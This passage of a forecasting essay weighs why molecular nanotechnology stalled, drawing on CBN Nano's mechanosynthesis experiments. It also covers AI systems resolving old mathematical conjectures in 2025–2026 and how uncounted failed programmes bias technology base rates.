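Jones is not convinced, because he thinks a few famous opponents cannot suppress a good idea for long when young scientists can make their names by proving a Nobel laureate wrong. He adds that the quarrel was mainly American and that other countries were free to try. He asks why China had not already developed the technology if it was easy.

This is a good answer to the claim that American hostility held back a technology that was nearly ready, but a weaker one to the claim that the technology was difficult and needed more money than any government would risk. Governments outside the United States could have funded a large programme, but Moriarty's grant was small, supporting one postdoctoral researcher and four students. Because these countries hardly tried, their lack of results is weak evidence about what a serious attempt would have achieved.

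Moriarty's experience supports practical difficulty as the explanation. Jones listed six obstacles in 2005, including friction, thermal noise, motor design and the tendency of very small pieces of diamond to rearrange their surfaces. He sees little progress on them since. He says experimenters in neighbouring fields often found Drexler's ideas exciting but thought the theorists had underestimated how hard they would be to carry out.

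Jones's conceptual explanation is more damaging to the programme. Drexler took living cells as proof that molecular machines are possible and then designed machines that resemble a factory, with stiff gears, bearings and conveyor belts. Cells work very differently. In water at body temperature, constant molecular collisions jostle everything at random (Brownian motion). Viscosity stops a moving part almost as soon as the force on it ends, and surfaces stick together strongly. Cells exploit these conditions. Their parts drift until they meet and fit together, and many of their machines work by changing shape.

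The synthetic systems that have succeeded resemble cells more than factories. Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular motors, and Ned Seeman founded the field of designing DNA strands that fold into chosen shapes. The particles that carry messenger RNA in covid vaccines assemble themselves. If Drexler started from the wrong physical model, more money would not have made his designs work, and Jones doubts that artificial intelligence would either.

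A supporter of Drexler can reply that a nanofactory would work in a vacuum, with no water to slow or jostle its parts. A vacuum would eliminate viscosity, but not friction, surface forces or thermal vibration in solids. It also would not help robots that travel through the bloodstream, one of the uses Kurzweil cared about most.

### Private work after 2008

The 2023 review was a fair summary of the published research, but by then Freitas and Merkle had been working in private for years. Freitas writes on his website that he put two technical books on hold in 2008, when he founded Nanofactory Corporation to pursue the same goals more directly. He has been its chief executive since June 2008, four months before Moriarty's experiments were due to begin. Since September 2017 he has also run a company called Nanofactory CBN.

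CBN is the Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints banknotes and passports and wanted security features that nobody could forge. Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills* reported in July 2019 that CBN had bought a California firm's nanotechnology assets a little over a year earlier and that many of the researchers had moved to Ottawa. The California firm was probably Freitas's, so the work very likely goes back to 2008. By 2019 the new company, CBN Nano Technologies, employed about 70 people.

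It also had far more money than Moriarty. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019), the project would cost C$220 million, more than eighty times Moriarty's grant, and the government would pay C$40 million of that. BetaKit reported that the other C$180 million was the company's own. Gordon McKechnie, a senior executive, said in Research Money's *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* that people had discussed the idea since the 1950s but nobody had been prepared to pay for it.

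McKechnie described his employer to the Ottawa Business Journal as "kind of a stealth technology company", but a forecaster could have found the project through a government press release or a patent application. Merkle, Freitas and seven colleagues had filed the application in November 2017. It became public in May 2018, and the United States granted the patent as *Systems and methods for mechanosynthesis* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2020). A search of only the scientific literature would have missed all this. Even the plan for the whole programme apparently went unpublished until 2025. Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap*, a web page they began in 2006, dates the full report "2008/2025".

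If a university group publishes nothing for ten years, it has probably stopped. A company that hopes to sell its inventions may keep quiet whether the work is going well or badly, so its silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A missed date is more informative. McKechnie said in 2019 that the company expected to establish within a year or two that atomically precise manufacturing was possible. It had announced no such result by the end of 2022, so a forecaster should have lowered the estimate a little. Private work also counts as past effort, so a forecaster who treated 2013 to 2023 as idle would have left out a decade of well-staffed attempts that had not yet produced a published success.

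### How inverted-mode microscopy works

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal needle less than a nanometre above a surface. When an experimenter applies a voltage, electrons cross the gap, and the current falls roughly tenfold for every extra 0.1 nanometres of distance. By tracking the current as the needle moves, the microscope maps the surface atom by atom. The needle can also push atoms or pick them up. But the experimenter seldom knows how the atoms at the end of the needle are arranged, and the arrangement can change with every contact. This makes reliable chemistry very hard, because the end of the needle is one of the two reacting surfaces.

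CBN's researchers swapped the roles of the two surfaces. They build on the end of the probe, which is blunt and flat, and use sharp molecules standing on the surface below as both tools and needles. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, describe how they removed a single hydrogen atom:

1. They etch a silicon chip to form a pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall and heat it to 1,200 °C for five minutes. The heat cleans the tip and blunts it, leaving a flat terrace tens of nanometres across with its atoms in regular rows. They coat this terrace with hydrogen, which makes it unreactive.
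2. They scatter tool molecules thinly over a second piece of silicon. Each molecule has a rigid cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom in it, three legs that bond to the silicon, and a head made of two carbon atoms capped with iodine. In the useful molecules the head points upwards.
3. They scan the pyramid across the molecules. Wherever the terrace passes over an upright molecule, the current flows through the molecule's head, and the microscope records an image of the terrace.
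4. They choose one molecule and raise the voltage until its iodine cap comes off, which exposes a highly reactive carbon atom.
5. They line this carbon atom up with the hydrogen atom they want to remove and set the voltage to zero. Then they move the probe 0.2 nanometres closer, pull it back and take another image. If nothing has changed, they try again, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time. In the example they describe, the hydrogen atom came off at 0.35 nanometres.
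6. They move the probe over a fresh molecule and use it to image the same spot, where a bright feature now marks the missing hydrogen atom.

Moving the probe causes the reaction. The hydrogen atom's energy would be about 2 electronvolts lower on the tool than on the silicon, but while the two are apart, a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps the atom in place. As the surfaces approach each other, the barrier shrinks and then disappears. Heat cannot push the atom over the barrier, because the experiments took place at 4.4 kelvin (about −269 °C), where the typical thermal energy is less than a thousandth of an electronvolt. The method worked in 27 of 28 trials.

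Freitas and Merkle are among the authors of this paper and of the two that followed in 2026.

### Placing carbon and removing silicon

In May 2026 the company reported that it could add atoms as well as remove them. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe using the same tool molecule to deliver the two carbon atoms in its head. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from opposite sides of a trough between rows of silicon atoms, which left a free bond on each side. The carbon pair bonded to one side as the probe approached. As the probe withdrew, the pair broke away from the tool, tipped over and bonded to the other side as well.

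They then put a second pair next to the first and lengthened each pair into a chain of four carbon atoms.

| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Lengthen one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of completing all eight atoms without a mistake. The largest pattern was an X made of nine separate pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. The structures stayed intact for days or weeks at 4 kelvin. The microscope does not identify elements directly, so Cowie and colleagues worked out what they had made by comparing the images with simulations and ruling out alternatives. Their identification of the single pair is more secure than that of the four-atom chain, because other experiments had already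 produced the pair by a different method, while nobody had reported the chain before.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating. It left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of a separate set of 197 trials, or 54%. In many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The researchers then designed a tool for removing silicon by replacing the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the head more tightly, and shortening the legs. This tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Even with no failures in 163 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. They used the tool to cut an L shape by removing about ten atoms in sequence. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they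 removed that too, a simple form of error correction.

These experiments largely answer Smalley's two best-known objections. The tools needed no extra fingers to control neighbouring atoms, because the hydrogen coating kept those atoms from reacting. In 351 attempts to place carbon, the tool took an unwanted hydrogen atom only nine times. Stickiness was a problem, as the 54% rate on bare silicon shows. Calculations put the bond between tool and cargo at 5.20 electronvolts and the bond between cargo and workpiece at 5.14, too close for theory to predict reliably which would break. The researchers got the outcome they wanted by preparing the surface in one case and redesigning the tool in the other.

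All the authors work or have worked for the company, which has filed patents on the technique. The company treats the underlying data as its property but will consider academic requests for it. Outsiders can check the published images and counts but cannot tell how many other tools and reactions the company tried without success.

### The distance left

The Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* lists the experiments that Freitas and Merkle considered necessary. They began publishing the list in 2006, long before they had these results, which makes it a useful yardstick.

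| Experiment, using mechanical force alone | Result in the three papers |
|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | Achieved on silicon |
| Add a hydrogen atom | None |
| Place a carbon pair | Achieved on silicon |
| Carry out several operations at one site | Achieved on silicon |
| Build a new structure on diamond by a repeatable sequence | New structures on silicon, none on diamond |
| Build a sizeable three-dimensional diamond-like structure | None |
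| Run many tools in parallel | None |

The list names diamond as the preferred material for the early experiments but does not require it, so the results on silicon count. Silicon is also useful in its own right, since the company hopes to make electronic and quantum devices. But the success does not show that the technique will work on diamond, because the probe has to form a clean, regular terrace when heated, and the researchers have demonstrated this only for silicon. They expect it to work for other semiconductors and for metals.

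All the carbon placements happened at 4 kelvin. Drexler's factories were supposed to run at room temperature, where, by the jitter formula, a part of the same stiffness moves about nine times as much. The removal of silicon at 77 kelvin is encouraging, but removing an atom is simpler than adding one in a chosen arrangement.

Errors would be a bigger obstacle. At a 93% success rate per operation, the chance of placing nine pairs in a row without a mistake is 54%, and for a hundred pairs it is about one in a thousand. To have an even chance of building Drexler's four-million-atom arm without a mistake, a machine adding one atom at a time could fail only about once in six million operations. Error correction would relax this requirement if the machine could detect and reverse each mistake.

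Speed is even further from the goal. The researchers work with one tool at a time and take a new image after every step. Even at one placement a minute, they would be 60 million times slower than a single device in *Nanosystems*, and a nanofactory would need an enormous number of those devices. Much of the delay comes from checking, which they could do less often as their success rates improve, but no improvement to a single microscope would make up the difference.

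### Which explanation the results favour

Practical difficulty is the explanation that best fits the results. CBN had dozens of scientists, microscopes it had built itself and a far larger budget than Moriarty's, yet it did not report the controlled removal of one hydrogen atom until December 2025. It may have succeeded earlier without announcing it, but an executive had predicted proof by about 2021. The company also demonstrated its method on silicon, the material Moriarty had turned to after ten months. Its main advance was a way to see and align the atoms on both sides of the gap, which addressed a problem close to the one Moriarty had raised before he ran any experiments. Simulations of ideal tools had done little to solve that problem.

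Money clearly mattered too. The published record was nearly empty for a decade while the best-funded group worked in private, and a sponsor willing to spend C$220 million got further than anyone had on a grant of £1.53 million. The results therefore support a modest version of the political explanation, that public agencies declined to fund slow, expensive work. They count against the stronger version popular among Drexler's supporters, that the technology would have arrived long ago if Smalley had not turned people against it. Hostile chemists had no control over the budget of Freitas's company, yet seventeen years passed between its founding and the first of these papers.

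The experiments hardly test Jones's conceptual explanation, so it still stands. They take place in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, with no water and very little thermal motion, and nothing the company has built is meant to move. A nanofactory would need bearings that turn without wearing out or seizing, motors to drive them, and some way to bring in raw materials while keeping stray molecules out. Building such machines requires placing atoms accurately, but the ability to do that is little evidence that the machines would run.

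A forecaster should therefore raise the estimate for atomically precise electronic devices by much more than the estimate for nanofactories. Suppose that in 2023 the forecaster had divided the path to a nanofactory into five stages: reliable placement of carbon, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, a machine that can build other machines, and a product large enough to see. If each stage had an even chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the overall probability would have been about 3%. Treating the first stage as complete doubles it to about 6%. The forecaster might also raise the odds for the second stage, which would use the same tools and reactions, but has little reason to change the odds for the motor. A stiff moving part, built by this method and still working after many cycles at 77 kelvin or above, would be the first direct evidence against Jones's explanation.

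## Old mathematical problems reopened by AI

An unsolved mathematical problem can be settled without a laboratory, whereas finding out whether a nanofactory would run would take many years of experiments. Mathematicians state the problem exactly, usually know when it was first posed, and can date its solution to the appearance of a correct proof. A disproof also settles a conjecture, so a false one need not occupy people forever, as an impossible machine might. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems began working through large numbers of old problems, which gave forecasters a rare chance to check how strong the evidence from decades of failure had been.

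### How long conjectures stay open

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes how the research group AI Impacts measured how long well-known conjectures had lasted. In 2014, the group listed conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. The group updated the list in 2020.

Averaging only the solved conjectures would understate the wait, because it leaves out those still open. The researchers therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics. If 20 conjectures are still open after 50 years and mathematicians resolve one at that age, the estimated share still open falls by a twentieth. A conjecture posed 40 years ago and still open counts as open for its first 40 years and then drops out of the calculation.

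The resulting curve is close to an exponential one with a half-life of 117 years, so the chance of a resolution in any year is

ln 2 / 117 ≈ 0.6%.

Davidson used this rate as one of the reference classes for his AGI forecast. In 2024, the rate would have implied that any open conjecture on the list had about a 6% chance of being resolved within ten years, whether it was 20 or 150 years old. For 500 such conjectures, that meant about three resolutions a year.

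One would expect the rate to fall with age, since mathematicians solve the easier problems first. The growth of mathematics may have hidden this effect, because far more people and methods are available to attack a problem from 1850 today than when it was first posed. Bergal also warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the rate look too high, and that very hard problems may become famous for being hard, which would make it look too low. The data for the longest waits are also thin.

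### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed more than a thousand problems in his papers and talks. Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, collects them on a website and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten of the open problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom replied that "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in existing papers, and Weil deleted his post, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*.

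A forecaster who counted the decades since Erdős posed those ten problems would have included years after they were solved as years of failure. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported more such cases after running a Gemini-based system on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The system settled 13. Eight already had solutions in the literature, and the other five solutions appeared to be new. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not difficult.

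Other groups had similar results that winter. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* reports that 15 problems were moved from open to solved on Bloom's site in the weeks after Christmas 2025, and that 11 of the solutions credited AI. The mathematician Terence Tao counted eight Erdős problems on which AI had made meaningful progress by itself and six on which it had found and extended earlier work. He thought AI suited the many obscure problems, a lot of them fairly easy, because it could try them all. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he calls this kind of search "tedious and thankless and not something humans want to do". He also warns that the successes are scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures".

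Bloom's site attracted people who, like AI, were a new source of effort. One of them, Wouter van Doorn, works in customer support and had nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics ten years earlier. He became the site's fourth most prolific commenter, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). This community might have solved some of the neglected problems without AI.

Neglect does not explain the results that followed in the spring and summer of 2026. Nature reports that Liam Price, an amateur who had not yet been to university, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196 with a strategy that surprised specialists. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture that, among *n* points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements in which the number of such pairs grows faster than *n* by a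 fixed power of *n*, which, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, contradicted what most mathematicians believed.

In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point in space to another point. According to the conjecture, if the Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, has the same nonzero value everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first. In the counterexample the determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different points land in the same place, so no map can undo it (Fortune, 2026). Mathematicians had failed to prove both conjectures because they were false.

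### Four thousand problems in October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model therefore made at least some progress on roughly 9% of them.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions amount to 6% of all the problems it attempted. For 42% of the 372, OpenAI had already supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The company withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that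 the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this computing time cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had earlier spent millions of dollars on computing to solve a single famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

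The solved problems included 90 from a list of 500 that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. At the AI Impacts rate of 0.6% a year, mathematicians would have needed more than thirty years to solve that many. That rate may have described the past well, but it measured how fast people solved problems with the methods they had, so it gave no information about how a different kind of solver would do.

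### Why the number of attempts matters

In August OpenAI published ten solutions to, or advances on, problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, spending less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), passed on a rumour in *OpenAI, updated* that the company had tried about 500 problems.

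Ten successes in 12 attempts would suggest that the model could solve almost any problem of this kind, while ten in 500 would suggest that it could solve only a few. The true success rate could be higher than the ten published results imply, because OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes them as a selection, and the company may have had other solutions that it did not publish.

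In February, by contrast, anyone could know the number of attempts in advance. A group of mathematicians had set ten research problems, called First Proof, that they had already solved privately. OpenAI ran a model on all ten and thought that at least five of the proofs were probably correct (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

| Test | Problems attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on the Erdős problems | 700 | 5 apparently new solutions, 8 found in the literature |
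| First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | At least 5 proofs probably correct |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 500, according to a rumour | 10 published results |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | About 234 full solutions, 138 with partial progress |

The models improved during these months, but the choice of problems also made a large difference. The First Proof problems were known to have proofs that a person could find, because their authors had found them, while nobody knew whether the open Erdős problems had such proofs.

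The October figure of 9% is too high for a typical open problem if OpenAI's staff chose problems they thought the model could manage, and too low if they first removed problems that earlier models had solved. Any such list also favours questions that someone can state exactly, so it leaves out much of what mathematicians do, such as deciding which new theory to build.

The 372 results are not independent either. For example, the model proved that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in rational numbers. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If a result that others rely on fails, several can fail together, as the three withdrawn manuscripts did.

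The roughly 3,600 problems without progress are weak evidence that AI cannot solve them, because most attempts were short and used only one model. The Riemann hypothesis shows how quickly such evidence can go out of date. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the important zeros of the zeta function, which control how the prime numbers are spaced, have a real part of exactly 1/2. In October OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues think this took far more than the usual three hours. In November Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Calegari (writing as Persiflage, 2026) expects many results of similar significance if AI progress continues at the past year's pace.

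A forecaster would learn more by giving each new model the same problems, because a rise in the share solved could not then be due to the choice of problems. Epoch AI, a research group, began doing this in July 2026. According to its *About FrontierMath* (2026), it runs leading models four times on each problem in a fixed collection, limits how much text a model can produce per run, and records the result on each problem's page.

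### The Unique Games Conjecture

Experts had worked for years on many of the October problems without solving them. Olle Häggström, a Swedish probability theorist, recognised several that he had tried and failed to solve in the 1990s and early 2000s. His *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026) links to five of these. The Decoder reports that earlier in the year the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers twice saw GPT-5.6 Pro solve, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. These problems must therefore have stalled for some reason other than neglect.

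The Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot in 2002, is a good case for examining that reason. Suppose someone has to colour the dots in a network, and each line between two dots comes with a rule. Once one dot has a colour, the rule allows exactly one colour for the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one dot and following the lines. Khot conjectured that the task becomes extremely hard when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. With enough colours, no efficient method could distinguish a network in which some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one in which no colouring obeys more than 1%, unless P = NP, which would make a huge range of apparently hard problems easy.

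The Unique Games Conjecture matters because many practical problems are too hard to solve exactly, so programmers settle for approximate answers. One example is Max Cut, the problem of dividing a network's dots into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between them. An efficient method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, no efficient method can guarantee any higher percentage unless P = NP. The conjecture has similar consequences for a large family of other problems.

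Complexity theorists prove such a result by translating a problem already known to be hard into the colouring problem. They replace each unknown value with a long coded message, designed so that a test can detect cheating by reading only a tiny part of it. One standard code, the long code, lists the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the value. If the value can be any of 10 colours, the message has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, bits.

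*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for many years. She wrote that OpenAI's proof uses "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", which is built recursively and is neither the long code nor the later short code. The model also proved the limits for Max Cut and related problems without using the conjecture. Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. She still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code.

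The new code suggests that the main obstacle was a missing idea. Neglect is an unlikely explanation, because the conjecture had been central to its field for two decades. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra had proved a weaker version that many researchers considered halfway to the full conjecture. Doubt may have slowed the work a little, since many of Moshkovitz's colleagues thought the conjecture was false and some looked for efficient methods that would disprove it. A forecaster in 2020 could have seen substantial recent progress, but could not have told from the record whether the last step would take two years or fifty.

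### VP versus VNP

VP versus VNP is a question about how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs. Leslie Valiant posed it in the late 1970s as an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. It comes down to comparing two formulas for a square table of numbers. For the table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, they are

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*.

For larger tables, both formulas use one product for every way of choosing exactly one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half.

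The minus signs make the determinant much easier to calculate. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so one can simplify the table until most of its entries are zero. For a table with 60 rows, this takes fewer than 75,000 multiplications. The same step changes the permanent, and the best known general methods for calculating it would take more than 10¹⁹ operations on a table of this size. Valiant's conjecture implies that, by any method, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

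On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with versions that Lean can check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

The proofs had to rule out every possible arrangement, including ones nobody has thought of. For unrestricted calculations of this type, the best bound anyone had proved for a specific formula dated from 1983 and was only slightly larger than the number of variables. The new theorem raises the bound above every fixed power of that number.

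Neglect does not explain the wait well here either. From 2001 Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni developed a large programme to attack the problem through geometry and symmetry, but other researchers later showed that one of its main strategies could not work. In 2021 Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas proved a strong bound for calculations with a fixed number of layers. People kept making progress on restricted versions but very little on the full problem, as one would expect if the available methods were too weak. Companies with different models then released proofs on the same day, so the best AI systems in general could probably prove the theorem by that autumn. It is harder to tell whether people lacked one decisive idea or the capacity to carry out a very long argument. If mathematicians can shorten the proofs to a few pages once they understand them, a missing idea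 is the more likely explanation.

### Proof without experiments

In mathematics, AI systems can try, fail and check their work with very little effort. The result about Riemann's function has a 199-page proof but a nine-line formal statement. People need to confirm that those nine lines express the intended claim, and a computer can then check the proof.

Understanding the proofs takes longer. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood yet. He expects mathematicians who understand them to find new uses for the ideas, some of them practical. But a correct proof establishes a theorem even if nobody can explain the proof well.

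This makes mathematics an unusually favourable case, and it is still unclear whether AI can restart stalled physical technologies as quickly. OpenAI's model could fail on some 3,600 problems and use up only computing time. CBN's researchers had to put a probe into a microscope at 4 kelvin and look to see whether a pair of carbon atoms had landed in the right place.

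## Counting the programmes that failed

Open mathematical problems stay listed until someone solves them, so anyone can count the failures as well as the successes. Nobody keeps such a list for technology. Historians write books about successful programmes, but a failed one may leave only some old grant reports and a few retired people who remember it. A success rate calculated from the surviving records is therefore usually too high.

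### Correcting a success rate

Suppose a forecaster finds ten technologies that each took 40 years of work. That makes 10 successes in 400 years, a rate of 2.5% a year. The forecaster then discovers forty similar programmes that each ran for 60 years without succeeding. They add 2,400 years and no successes, so the rate becomes

10 / (400 + 2,400) = 0.36% a year.

The chance that a new programme succeeds within 20 years falls from 40% to 7%.

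As with mathematical conjectures that are still open, the forecaster should count the 60 years as time without success and assume nothing about later years. Statisticians call such cases censored. Two common mistakes make the rate too high:

| Treatment of the forty unfinished programmes | Yearly rate | Success within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 10/400 = 2.5% | 40% |
| Assume each succeeded in its 60th year | 50/2,800 = 1.8% | 30% |
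| Count 60 years without success for each | 10/2,800 = 0.36% | 7% |

The opposite mistake is to assume that a programme still running will never succeed.

Short failures lower the rate less than long ones. If sponsors had closed all forty programmes after ten years, the rate would be 10/800, or 1.25%. Idle years should not count. If people worked on each of the forty programmes for only 20 of the 60 years, the rate would be 10/1,200, or 0.83%.

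The calculation treats all the programmes as equally promising, which they seldom are. Suppose instead that a fifth of programmes are workable, with a 2.5% chance of success each year, and the rest are impossible. After 60 years without success, the probability that a programme is workable has fallen from 20% to 5%, and its chance of success in the next year is 0.13%. Even the corrected rate of 0.36% would then be nearly three times too high for a programme that old. It would also be too high for a programme that sponsors dropped because the work was going badly.

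### Two lists with missing failures

Davidson's most important reference class is ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years. In an online discussion, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he acknowledged that the list "omits the many failed projects".

If the average was also about 75 years, these successes alone suggest a rate of 1/75 a year. For the true rate to be 1/300, the value Davidson adopted, there would have to be three unlisted 75-year failures for each success on the list. For his lower bound of 1/3000, there would have to be 39. Most abandoned projects are much shorter, so it would take more of them to lower the rate by the same amount. Thirty failures of seven and a half years each would have the same effect as three of 75 years. His correction is therefore plausible,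 but nobody has counted the failures to check it.

AI Impacts, the research group that timed mathematical conjectures, has also studied interruptions in progress. Its *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers 11 data series, including the fuel efficiency of tractors, the land speed record and the length of bridge spans. The series contain 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years. The researchers identified the plateaus by eye and did no statistical analysis. Two of the 18, both in the energy of particle accelerators, were slowdowns rather than complete stops.

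The average of 21 years underestimates how long a plateau lasts, because in four of the 18 cases progress had apparently not resumed when the data ended. The altitude record for people, for example, had stood for 53 years by 2023. The plateaus had lasted about 376 years in total, and 14 of them had ended, a rate of one ending per 27 years of plateau. At that rate, about half of all plateaus would end within 20 years.

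The AI Impacts data cover only technologies that already worked, so they are less encouraging for stalled programmes than they look. A technology has to work before anyone can record its speed or efficiency for decades. Tractors and bridges were useful throughout their plateaus, so engineers had reasons to keep building them. Molecular manufacturing has no comparable record, because nobody has built a nanofactory. The fusion designs are an intermediate case, since physicists have measured their performance for decades without producing useful power. The figures are therefore some guide to whether a working technology will improve again, but a poor guide to whether an untried one will ever work.

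### Lists written before the outcome

A list written before anyone knows the results avoids much of this bias, because nobody can remove the failures later. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright had eight experts rate every item on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that came true to "What were they thinking?". By their average ratings, about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the four rated best, and human hibernation lasting months or years was among the four rated worst.

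Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. They may have meant only that each innovation had a good chance. But they also gave odds of up to five to one in favour (a probability of 83%) to 25 "less likely" innovations on a second list. The 100 on the main list should have been more likely than that, so Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

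If work on all 100 began in 1967, a 45% success rate over 33 years is about 1.8% a year. This is higher than the 1.3% from Davidson's 11 successes, even though the 1967 list includes failures. Many items on that list were modest extensions of existing devices, such as new uses for lasers, while Davidson chose major advances. So the choice of technologies can affect a base rate more than survivorship bias does.

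*MIT Technology Review* has published a list of ten breakthrough technologies almost every year since 2001, for a total of about 250 entries. The 2013 list included deep learning. The 2015 list included Project Loon, Google's plan to provide internet access from balloons, which its parent company closed in 2021. The magazine's editors usually pick technologies that are attracting money and seem close to use, so a success rate calculated from these lists would overstate the chances of a programme that its sponsors had abandoned.

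### Technologies that disappointed

The consulting firm Gartner has published charts of emerging technologies since 1995. They place each technology on the "hype cycle", a curve that rises to a peak of inflated expectations, falls into a trough of disillusionment and then climbs slowly towards everyday use. In this model, disappointment is a normal stage on the way to success, which would make a stall much less worrying.

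The investor Michael Mullany found no review of the old charts, so he wrote one, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He followed more than 200 technologies from chart to chart. More than 50 appeared on only one year's chart, and only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, moved along the curve even roughly as the model predicts. Some successful technologies skipped the early stages. Smartphones, for example, first appeared in 2006, already past the trough.

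The Economist's *Free exchange* column later extended Mullany's work with more Gartner data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, from excitement to disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If both figures use the same definitions, about half of all breakthrough technologies reach the trough.

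A 2020 analysis by Jari Kaivo-oja, cited in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), seems to contradict this. It found that most of the 151 technologies it examined went through all five stages before achieving widespread acceptance. Both results could be right if the 151 were mostly technologies that people eventually accepted. Such a sample can show what path successful technologies take, but not how often a disappointing technology becomes successful.

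A recovery rate of two in five is probably too high for most stalled research. Gartner's analysts pick technologies that companies are already excited about, and many of these have products on sale. The trough is also a low point in a technology's reputation, so it can include technologies that are improving steadily and have not stalled.

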